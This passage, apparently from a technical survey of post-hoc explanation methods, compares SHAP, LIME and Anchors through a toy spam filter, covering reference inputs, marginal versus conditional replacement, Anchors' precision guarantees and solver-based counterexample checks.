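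The explanations in every row of the table satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry, so the theorem singles out one explanation only after someone has chosen the reference inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, treat this choice as part of the question that the explanation answers. The first row explains why the filter flagged this message when it would not flag an empty one. The second explains why the output is 1 instead of the average, 3/4. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average may not match any possible case, and this filter never outputs 3/4.

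Sarpong and Commey list several common choices, including an input of all zeros, the average input, a sample of training data and a blurred copy of an image. They conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and want researchers to report the ones they made.

### Tests of efficiency and intuition

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with IME's sampling and with LIME on two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its features, and the other used only 3 of its 100. They explained one input for each tree and repeated every estimate 200 times for each number of model queries. With the same number of queries, Kernel SHAP came closer to the Shapley values than IME because its regression estimates all the features' contributions together.

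The test covers only two trees and two inputs. The tested version of Kernel SHAP also used a form of Lasso, which suits a tree that ignores 97 of its features. LIME converged to different values, and in the 2016 paper it reversed the direction of some effects in the ten-feature tree. This confirms that the kernel matters, but it does not show that LIME was wrong, since LIME is not designed to estimate Shapley values.

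In a second experiment, crowd workers read two short stories and divided credit for the outcome of each. In the first, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, one dollar for each question the top scorer got right. Fifty-two people divided the money among the men.

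The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The second man gets $2 because he adds $4 if he joins before the first man and nothing if he joins after. Lundberg and Lee found that people's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

These tasks favoured SHAP, since Shapley values are designed to divide a total fairly. The result suggests that people find such divisions plausible, but the tasks did not test whether the contributions help anyone predict what a model will do. The contributions can mislead people about this. In the sickness score example, fever contributes +1 to the score of 2, but the score would rise to 5 if the fever went away.

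### What the contributions add up to

Kernel SHAP guarantees that the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_M = f(x) − φ₀.

The regression forces the contributions to add up to this total, so the total is correct even when Kernel SHAP has sampled too few sets to estimate each contribution well. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual contributions are accurate.

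As with IME, a user cannot work out from even exact contributions how the prediction would change if a feature changed, because each contribution averages the feature's effect over many combinations of known and unknown features. In the two-word filter, "prize" can have a contribution of 1/2 even though deleting it alone does not change the prediction.

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a contribution of +2. That person might try to raise x further, but any change in x would lower the output, because 2 is its maximum.

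The sizes of the contributions can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies its features, and the features are independent and each average zero, every feature gets the same contribution. For the inputs 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. Yet adding 1 to the first input raises the product by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the practical consequences of their impossibility theorem on neural networks trained on real data. SHAP performed close to random guessing at finding changes that would improve a person's outcome and at detecting features the model should not rely on. On simple tabular data, LIME and gradients could do better. On images, every method they tried performed comparably to guessing.

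### Marginal or conditional replacement

When features depend on each other, the contributions also vary with how the method fills in the unknown features. Marginal replacement draws their values without regard to the known features, while conditional replacement draws them only from inputs that share the known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement, but Kernel SHAP uses marginal replacement, which is much easier to compute. They justified this by assuming that the features are independent, in which case both kinds of replacement give the same result.

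An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, can be restated as a filter that looks only for "prize". Suppose half of all real messages contain both "prize" and "wire" and the other half contain neither. For the message (1,1), the two kinds of replacement give these contributions:

| Replacement | "prize" | "wire" |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
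| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Conditional replacement credits "wire" because anyone who learns that a real message contains "wire" can infer that it also contains "prize". Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake, since the filter never uses "wire". In their view, an explanation should describe how a program's inputs cause its output, and someone can change one input without changing the others, even if the real-world properties behind them always occur together. They concluded that Kernel SHAP computes the right quantity and that Lundberg and Lee's definition needs correcting.

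Aas and colleagues take the opposite view. They extended Kernel SHAP with several ways to estimate the conditional distributions, such as giving more weight to training records that resemble the instance on the known features. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, the original Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all of their versions once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In another, with ten features and a model built from many decision trees, the original's average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best version.

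They also explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, conditional replacement identified one group of features as the main reason for a higher risk, but marginal replacement identified the same group as lowering the risk the most.

The simulations cannot show which approach is right, because each group measured error against the definition it was defending. Aas and colleagues measured the distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models with correlated features and found marginal replacement more accurate, but they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, which is what marginal replacement gives.

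A better argument for conditional replacement is that it avoids unrealistic inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, says that a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance. Conditional replacement can also help an auditor find proxies. If a lender's model uses postcodes that closely track ethnicity, conditional replacement can give ethnicity a contribution even though changing it alone would not affect the output.

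Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Marginal replacement relies on unrealistic inputs, while conditional replacement requires estimating how the unknown features are distributed for every set of known ones, and the data may be too sparse for that. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. If only one training record has an income of exactly 41,237, for example, conditioning on that income leaves a single record to average over. If that record is the instance being explained, income alone appears to account for the entire prediction.

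Conditional values also depend on which features the user lists. Suppose "prize" and "wire" occur independently, each in half of all messages, and "transfer" appears exactly when "wire" does. If the user lists only "prize" and "wire", each gets 1/8 from the original two-word filter. If the user also lists "transfer", which the filter doesn't use, a formula from Kumar and colleagues gives each of the three words 1/12, so the contribution of "prize" falls by a third.

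Another proposal, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), models the effects of changing a feature in the real world, including any changes it causes in other features. This requires knowing which features cause which, and the classifier and training data may not supply that knowledge.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. Janzing and colleagues noted that the SHAP package's tool for tree models had switched to marginal replacement, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard. The two approaches measure different things. For the filter that looks only for "prize", marginal replacement shows that the filter ignores "wire", while conditional replacement shows what the presence of "wire" indicates about how the filter will treat a real message.

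### How often LIME and SHAP disagree

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They called this the disagreement problem. Rank correlation is 1 if two explanations put the features in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

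Some disagreement between SHAP and LIME is expected even when both work as intended. Aas and colleagues note that SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average over all inputs, while LIME explains how it differs from an average over similar ones. A feature that is typical of an unusual group may therefore matter in SHAP's comparison but not in LIME's.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studied how LIME and SHAP respond when a model receives age in ranges instead of exact years. With SHAP, age's contribution tended to change more when the prediction changed more, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.76. The correlation for LIME was only about 0.10. LIME's explanations of the same instance also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

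The study gives three possible reasons for the difference but could not determine which was responsible. LIME's intercept may absorb a change in the prediction, its linear surrogate may fit a stepped function poorly, or its random variation may hide a real effect. If either of the last two is correct, LIME's apparent stability when the ranges change is a fault.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across models that perform almost equally well. LIME tended to name the same top feature for every model, while SHAP's explanations varied more. LIME's stability is useful if the models do rely on the same feature, but misleading if LIME has missed a difference between them. A separate check tested whether explanations matched the models' responses to changed features. LIME and SHAP each failed in about 14% of the cases where the check applied.

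### Credit for a feature that could not matter

The conflict that Huang and Marques-Silva found between IME's contributions and sufficient conditions also affects SHAP, which can credit features that belong to no minimal sufficient condition for the prediction. They call such features irrelevant. The filter from the earlier example looks for "wire" in messages with an attachment and for "prize" in messages without one. It lets through a message that has an attachment and contains "prize" but not "wire", and the attachment and the absence of "wire" are enough to guarantee that result.

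With all eight possible inputs as reference inputs, the contributions towards flagging the message are:

| Feature | Contribution | Part of the minimal sufficient condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment present | −1/4 | Yes |
| "wire" absent | −3/8 | Yes |
| "prize" present | +1/8 | No |

They add up to −1/2, the difference between the output of 0 and the average output of 1/2. "Prize" gets credit because it makes a flag more likely when nobody knows whether the message has an attachment, even though it makes no difference once that is known.

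Huang and Marques-Silva also found that the SHAP software's results almost never matched the exact Shapley values, even in how they ranked the features. Some of the mismatch may come from different reference inputs, since their exact calculation weighted every possible input equally.

One reply to their main objection is that a conflict between contributions and sufficient conditions is harmless because the two measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, they answer that they cannot see any meaning for the contributions that would not mislead people making decisions. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "influence" means influence on the average output, but false if it means helping to guarantee this particular prediction, which is how a reader could easily take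 it.

Several later papers keep Shapley's rule but change what it divides. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the flaws in SHAP scores to the use of average outputs and proposes replacements, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant, and calls for it to work when the classifier's categories are not numbers.

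One way to meet both requirements is to give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, then use Shapley's rule to split the total of 1 among the features. In the example above, the attachment and the absence of "wire" get 1/2 each, and "prize" gets 0. For the original two-word filter and the message (1,1), each word gets 1/2. These scores need no reference inputs, but computing them requires knowing which sets guarantee the prediction. With many features, checking even one set by queries alone can require trying every combination of values for the features outside it.

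## Anchors: if-then rules that are sufficient for a prediction

It is often impractical to check, by querying a classifier, whether a set of feature values guarantees a prediction. Anchors instead searches for a rule that almost guarantees it, such as "if the message contains 'prize', the filter flags it". The researchers who built LIME also built Anchors, and described an early version in *Nothing Else Matters*, a 2016 workshop paper, and the full system in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018).

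### Where an explanation applies

A LIME explanation does not show which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When the network classifies a sentence containing "not bad" as positive, LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient. A reader who saw only this explanation might expect "not" to push the network towards a positive classification in a sentence containing "not good" as well, where it does the opposite. The coefficient is correct for sentences close to the first one, but the reader cannot tell how close they have to be.

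Readers can tell from a rule which inputs it covers. The anchor for the first sentence is "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the prediction is positive", so it does not cover a sentence without "bad". This matters because Ribeiro and colleagues judged explanations by how often people are right when they feel able to predict what a model will do. In their view, people who are confident but often wrong have not understood the model.

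### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a list of conditions that the instance x meets. Let D be the perturbation distribution, and D(z|A) the same distribution restricted to perturbations z that meet every condition in A. Then

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from D(z|A),

cov(A) = the probability that z meets A, with z drawn from D.

The rule is an anchor if prec(A) is at least τ, a threshold that the user chooses. The exact precision is usually impossible to calculate, so the system accepts a rule if

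P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. τ allows a rule to have some exceptions, and δ allows for the occasional unlucky sample that makes a bad rule look good. A rule that lists every feature value of the instance always has a precision of 1, but it is useless for predicting other instances. The system therefore looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that pass.

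The two-word filter has four possible rules for the message (1,1). If all four messages are equally likely, their precision and coverage are:

| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1 |
| "prize" is present | 1 | 1/2 |
| "wire" is present | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both are present | 1 | 1/4 |

The two middle rules are equally good, but the system reports only one of them. A reader who sees only "prize is present" may wrongly conclude that deleting "prize" would get the message through.

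### Searching for a rule

With 20 possible conditions there are more than a million rules, so the system builds them up one condition at a time. In each round it does the following:

1. It extends each rule kept from the previous round by one more condition, in every possible way.
2. It estimates the precision of these candidates by sampling, and keeps the B most precise.
3. For each rule it keeps, it samples further until the confidence bounds on its precision show whether the rule passes the threshold τ.
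4. It records the passing rule with the largest coverage so far. From then on it ignores any rule with less coverage, because adding conditions can never increase coverage.

The search ends when no candidates remain. Ribeiro and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several rules at once, in their case ten. The 2016 version kept only one and looked for the shortest rule, so it could not recover from a poor first choice.

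Step 2 could waste many queries on clearly bad candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by treating the step as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out and wants to find the best one in as few plays as possible. Here each candidate rule is a machine. A play means drawing a perturbation that meets the rule and querying the classifier, and it counts as a win if the prediction is the same as for the instance.

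Ribeiro and colleagues use an existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples from two candidates: the one with the highest average precision so far, and whichever of the others has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than ε above the first's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1, and each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

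For the two-word filter, the first round has two candidates, "prize is present" and "wire is present". The filter flags every sample from either rule, so both pass. The rule with both conditions covers only a quarter of messages, so the search discards it and ends. The system replaces its recorded rule only when another has larger estimated coverage. The word the user sees therefore depends on the order of the candidates and on random error in the coverage estimates.

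### Perturbations for text, tables and images

For text, the paper's system replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tables, it keeps the values that the rule fixes and copies all the others from a random row of real data. This preserves the correlations among the copied features, which LIME's table software breaks, but it still breaks their correlations with the fixed features. For example, a rule containing "married" might be tested on a 15-year-old's record with the marital status changed to "married".

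For images, the system keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the results are bizarre, but they can be revealing. An image network still classified composites as a beagle, with over 90% confidence, when parts of the dog were placed underwater, in the sky or on a human body. *GANchors* (2019) instead uses a generative model to fill in the rest of the picture, so that the samples look more like real data.

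Anchors can also expose flaws in a model. One system answered questions about a photograph of a dog, and the anchor for its answer "dog" was the word "What". It gave the same answer to "What floor is featured in this picture?" Another model predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, and one of its anchors included the conditions "male" and "black". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using that model for bail decisions would be unfair.

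### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME on data about incomes, re-arrests and loans, using three kinds of classifier for each. A simulated user took the explanation of one prediction and applied it to new cases. With an anchor, the user made a prediction only if the new case met the rule. These predictions agreed with the classifier 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the data and the classifier. A user who applied LIME's weighted sum to every case agreed with the classifier 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

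That second user is a weak baseline, since nobody should apply a local explanation everywhere. The researchers added a LIME user who predicted only when the surrogate's probability was above a threshold. They tuned the threshold on the test data so that this user was as precise as the Anchors user. LIME then covered more cases in five of the nine combinations, and Anchors in four. On this evidence, the advantage of a rule is that people know when to use it, not that it covers more cases. Real LIME users could not have found the right thresholds, which ranged from 67% to 91%.

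A single anchor usually covers few cases. For boosted trees trained on the re-arrest data, the average anchor applied to 4.8% of test cases. Ten anchors chosen by a version of submodular pick together covered about half.

### The user study

The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and re-arrest data, they looked at ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. At each stage they predicted the classifier's output for ten new cases. They also predicted a question-answering system's answers to 20 questions about each of two images, before and after seeing explanations. Each participant used LIME for one data set and one image, and Anchors for the others. They were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

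Each cell in the table gives precision (the share of answers that were correct), coverage (the share of cases that participants answered) and the average time per prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 54.8%, 79.6%, 29.8 s | 68.3%, 89.2%, 28.5 s | 100%, 43.1%, 13.0 s |
| Re-arrests | 83.1%, 63.5%, 35.7 s | 98.1%, 55.4%, 24.6 s | 97.8%, 24.6%, 14.4 s |
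| First image | 61.5%, 39.8%, 18.7 s | 57.5%, 71.5%, 8.6 s | 93.0%, 31.9%, 5.4 s |
| Second image | 68.4%, 30.8%, 13.9 s | 76.3%, 54.2%, 11.1 s | 98.9%, 27.3%, 3.7 s |

Participants with an anchor were faster on every task and rarely wrong. A second anchor raised their coverage to 62.3% on incomes and 45.4% on re-arrests, with precision of 87.4% and 95.8%. With two LIME explanations, precision was 89.9% on incomes and 72.9% on re-arrests. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

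Multiplying precision by coverage gives the share of all cases that participants predicted correctly, which was higher with LIME than with anchors on all four tasks. Out of 100 income cases, participants with one LIME explanation got about 61 right and 28 wrong, while those with one anchor got 43 right and none wrong. People mainly learned from anchors when not to predict, which is valuable if a wrong prediction is worse than a missing one.

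Hase and Bansal objected that a test that lets people abstain favours very narrow explanations. They also pointed out that the study did not balance cases by whether the model was right, so participants could do well by guessing the true answer. Their own experiment avoided both problems and found no statistically significant gain from Anchors. One of their examples shows why a sufficient condition may not help. The anchor for a film review was the single word "bittersweet". When they replaced that word and two others, the rule no longer applied, so it could not help participants predict the model's new answer.

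*MaNtLE* (2023), which introduces a system that writes explanations in plain sentences, reports a similar test on income data. After people read anchors, their predictions of the model's behaviour improved in 19% of cases and got worse in 31%. The figures were 15% and 38% for LIME, and 46% and 19% for the new system.

### What the guarantee covers

The 2018 paper describes anchors as faithful by construction and refers to "high-probability guarantees" in its abstract. The system estimates a rule's precision under the chosen perturbation distribution and guarantees only that, with high probability, this precision is at least τ. The rule's precision on real inputs can be different.

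Suppose a filter flags every message containing "prize" unless it also contains "raffle". If 4% of the perturbations contain "raffle", the rule "prize is present" has a precision of 96% and passes. But the rule is wrong whenever a message also contains "raffle", so at a charity where half the messages with "prize" contain both words, it would be right only half the time. More queries wouldn't reveal this problem, because they would only bring the estimate closer to 96%.

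The gap can be small, at least for tabular data. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, applied Anchors to random forests on three data sets. Of the unseen records that met a rule, 92%, 96% and 95% received the same prediction as the explained record. But they object that precision is an average over everything the rule covers, so a rule can pass even if it fails badly in part of its range. Their alternative requires the prediction to be stable for every combination of values that the rule allows for its own features.

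They also found that Anchors could give different rules for the same input. On one data set, explaining the same record repeatedly produced seven different rules on average. Most rules were short. On a health data set, 704 of 991 rules had a single condition, but one had 16.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves the strongest form of the objection about exceptions. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of inputs that the prediction alone left possible. If the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 rules out no such pattern. The tree can give the sampled inputs any labels by isolating them in tiny regions, and still have the stated precision overall. An anchor becomes informative if its precision is exactly 1 or if the user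 knows a limit on the tree's depth.

The theorem is about what a user can deduce with certainty. A rule with 95% precision still supports a good guess about the prediction for an input drawn from the perturbation distribution. But it does not guarantee the prediction for any particular person, and someone challenging a decision may need that guarantee.

### How Anchors behaves on text

The released software for text differs from the system in the paper. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that by default the software replaces each word outside the rule with probability one half, using a placeholder for an unknown word. It also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and may require a collection of texts that the user does not have.

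They analysed an idealised version of Anchors that checks every possible rule, applied to classifiers based on TF-IDF scores. This version never includes a word in an anchor if the classifier ignores it, but the released software sometimes does. In 100 runs on one review, some of the anchors included the word "indie", which had a weight of zero in the classifier.

Repeating a word can make it disappear from the explanation. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor contains both words. But the software replaces each occurrence of a word separately, whereas LIME by default removes them all together. If "very" occurs m times, the chance that every copy is replaced is 1/2^m, so the rule "good is present" has a precision of 1 − 1/2^m. This is 93.75% with four copies, just below the threshold, and 96.9% with five. A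 fifth "very" therefore removes the word from the anchor, although the classifier still requires both words.

The same arithmetic applies to the two-word filter. If a message contains "prize" three times and "wire" twice, the filter fails to flag a perturbation only when all five occurrences are removed, which happens about 3% of the time. Even a rule with no conditions then has a precision of about 97%, so an explanation could omit both of the words that caused the flag.

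When several rules would be enough, Anchors picks the shortest. Lopardo and colleagues proved that if a classifier checks for either "good" or the pair "not" and "bad", and a review contains all three words, the anchor is "good" alone. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, found that LIME gives all three words positive coefficients, with the largest for "good". LIME therefore shows every word the classifier checks for, but not that "not" and "bad" work only as a pair. Anchors gives a correct rule but omits the pair. On long film reviews, LIME took 0.7 seconds on average, compared with 34 for Anchors.

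For classifiers that compute a weighted sum, the idealised version adds the words with the highest positive weights first, after adjusting for how rare each word is, until the rule is precise enough. It never adds words that count against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues tested this on the released software by comparing each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The average overlap, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.69 on restaurant reviews but only 0.32 on long film reviews. When they kept only predictions with a probability below 0.75, the figures rose to 0.82 and 0.59. If a classifier is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold and the software picks among them more or less at random. Neural networks gave similar results when the researchers ranked words by the network's gradient instead of fixed weights.

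### Long rules, empty rules and conflicts

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that predictions of rare classes, or predictions near the classifier's decision boundary, may need long rules that apply to very few cases. In their example, a classifier gives a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction has nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. It shows little except that the prediction is fragile, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case.

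Very common predictions have the opposite problem. *Anchors*, the documentation for another implementation, Alibi, notes that the system can return a rule with no conditions, especially when one category is far more common than the others. Suppose "prize" and "wire" each occur independently in 2% of messages. The two-word filter then lets through 96% of messages, so a rule with no conditions, which amounts to "the filter lets everything through", is precise enough to explain why it let through the message (0,0).

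That rule also applies to the message (1,1), for which the anchor "prize is present" gives the opposite prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, because each rule is precise and submodular pick tends to select rules that overlap little. If a conflict occurs, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the threshold. Raising it to 0.99 removes the conflict in this example, because the anchor for (0,0) must then include the absence of both words.

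*ReasonX* found that a higher threshold made the rules longer and reduced their coverage. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) found that it also increased the number of different rules across six data sets, so fewer predictions shared an explanation. *ReasonX* takes its rules from its surrogate tree instead of running a new search for each instance. Its rules were longer than those from Anchors, but on average they were more precise and covered more cases, and the system was roughly 10 to 100 times faster. However, it sometimes returns no rule because the tree's confidence for the instance is too low.

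## What guarantees queries can and cannot give

An anchor can pass its precision test and still have exceptions. This problem comes from relying on queries alone, so a better search would not solve it. It affects every system in this family unless the system can query every input its explanation covers.

### Two classifiers with the same answers

Suppose an explanation implies that a classifier would flag a certain message, and nobody has queried that message. A second classifier could be identical except that it lets this message through. Both classifiers give the same answer to every query made so far, so a system that has only the answers must give the same explanation for both. The explanation is right about one classifier and wrong about the other, so the answers are not enough to certify it. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because identical answers lead to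 identical next queries.

For the two-word filter, two queries are enough to prove that the presence of "prize" guarantees a flag, because the rule covers only the messages (1,1) and (1,0). Suppose a larger filter checks for "prize" and 30 other words. The same rule then covers 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, messages, because each of the other words can be present or absent. One unflagged message among them would disprove the rule. Without further assumptions, proving it requires querying all 1.07 billion.

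### 10,000 queries without an exception

Suppose a system draws 10,000 of these messages uniformly at random and the filter flags them all. If a share p of the covered messages were exceptions, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The sample therefore gives 95% confidence that at most 3 messages in 10,000 are exceptions, which still allows about 320,000 exceptions among the 1.07 billion messages.

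If the rule had only one exception, 10,000 queries would have about a 1 in 107,000 chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take 3.2 billion random queries, three times the number of messages, because random draws repeat some messages.

Estimating the rule's precision takes far fewer queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 queries are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the rule leaves 30 words free or 3,000. IME's error bound is a guarantee of the same kind, and neither bound shows that a set of feature values fixes the prediction.

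Even a small exception rate can matter a lot, because real messages make up a tiny fraction of the 1.07 billion combinations. If a mail provider's users had received 100,000 different messages containing "prize", all of them could be among the 320,000 possible exceptions.

Many of the inputs used to compute an estimate may be impossible. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, adding random noise to census records produced physically impossible people, such as ones with negative capital gains, 72.86% of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.20%. An average over such inputs can be precise and still reveal little about real people.

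### Checking explanations by exact reasoning

Someone who can see inside a classifier can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions without trying every input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. They translated each model into logical and arithmetic constraints. To check a rule, they used a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the constraints or proves that none exist, and searched for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different prediction.

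One small model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same data set also meets the rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The exact method gave six conditions instead: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies anything that meets all six as a reptile.

The main test used larger models, with 50 trees per class, and covered explanations of every distinct record in five data sets. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) later added results for SHAP. The table shows the share of explanations for which the solver found at least one counterexample.

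| Data set | Distinct records | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 5,579 | 61.3% | 70.7% | 80.5% |
| Loans | 4,414 | 24.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Re-arrests, North Carolina | 3,696 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 99.4% |
| Re-arrests, COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 63.0% | 99.7% |

Under this very strict standard, an explanation is wrong if even one combination of feature values is a counterexample, including a combination that no real person has. Anchors requires only that a rule is usually right, so a rule with 1% exceptions can meet that requirement and still fail the stricter standard.

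Neither LIME nor SHAP is presented as giving sufficient conditions. To test LIME, Ignatiev and colleagues asked it for as many features as an exact explanation of the same prediction contained, then treated the instance's values for those features as a rule. The table therefore shows how often LIME's chosen features fail to guarantee the prediction, not how often its coefficients are wrong. Ignatiev acknowledges that the negative results assume an explanation should hold over the whole feature space, and says that exact methods can also work with a restricted space.

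The results still show that a short list of features is not necessarily a guarantee. On the German credit data, Anchors' rules had 2.2 conditions on average, while the shortest rules with no exceptions had 6.3. On the loan data, where Anchors did well, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4. A short rule can guarantee the model's prediction only if that prediction depends on so few features.

Some explanations had no counterexamples but included features they did not need. On the German credit data, 37.0% of the SHAP explanations had no counterexamples, and all of those included unneeded features. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) found the same pattern in a later test of LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Few explanations were correct when the test used no background knowledge about the features, and most of the correct ones could have been shorter.

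### Counting the exceptions to anchors

A counterexample proves that a rule can fail but does not show how often. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, estimated how many exceptions a rule has when the classifier is a binarized neural network, whose weights and internal signals are all 1 or −1. Such a network can be written as a logical formula, and a counting program can then estimate how many inputs satisfy it.

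They explained 300 predictions from each of three data sets. The next table compares the average precision Anchors reported with the average from the counts, as Ignatiev summarised them. The last column counts only inputs that differ from the instance on at most half of the features the rule leaves free.

| Data set | Reported by Anchors | Counted over all combinations | Counted near the instance |
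|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Loans | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Re-arrests | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The program guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, with 80% confidence, but its errors in practice are typically around 4%. Counting errors are therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

Narodytska and colleagues concluded that Anchors' estimates were unrealistically high for several data sets. But Anchors fills in the free features with values copied from real records, while the counts give every combination equal weight. Both figures can be correct because they average over different inputs. Narodytska and colleagues also point out that random sampling could have measured the precision over all combinations efficiently. A user with query access could therefore have found the figure of 0.67 without seeing inside the network. Queries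 can measure precision under either distribution but cannot determine which one matters to the user.

The shortfall can also appear when the inputs are meant to be realistic. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) used a model of how digit images are distributed to fill in the pixels that an anchor left free. For a classifier that distinguished 3s from 5s, the prediction stayed the same with an average probability of 0.66, compared with a target of 0.95. The 0.66 figure depends on how well the model of digit images represents real digits.

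### When exact contributions are uninformative

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues makes precise how little exact contributions can guarantee about a classifier's behaviour near the instance. It treats the user's task as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers it". The user sees only the contributions. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

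specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the contributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so the contributions offer no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The proof builds on the problem described for IME, where two models can get the same contribution even though one's output is rising at the instance and the other's is falling. Changing the models' outputs only for distant reference inputs is enough to make the contributions match.

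The theorem has several conditions:

- The method's contributions must add up as IME's do, and it must treat non-interacting features separately. This covers SHAP and integrated gradients, but not LIME or plain gradients.
- The feature must have a range of possible values around the instance, and some reference inputs must lie outside the range that the user is asking about. The proof can be extended to features with a limited set of values, but not to yes-or-no features like those of the two-word filter.
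- The family of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, while linear models are not.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so a user could still do better on typical ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of reference inputs, the sign of the contribution differed from the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. In their experiments with real networks, SHAP performed close to random guessing, which also suggests that the problem is not limited to contrived models.

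*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result. For very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, one score per feature cannot represent the function, but scores for groups of features can. In the two-word filter, for example, no pair of separate word scores reproduces all four outputs. Scoring each word 1 and the pair −1 does, if the pair's score counts only when both words are present.

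### Auditing explanations without choosing the queries

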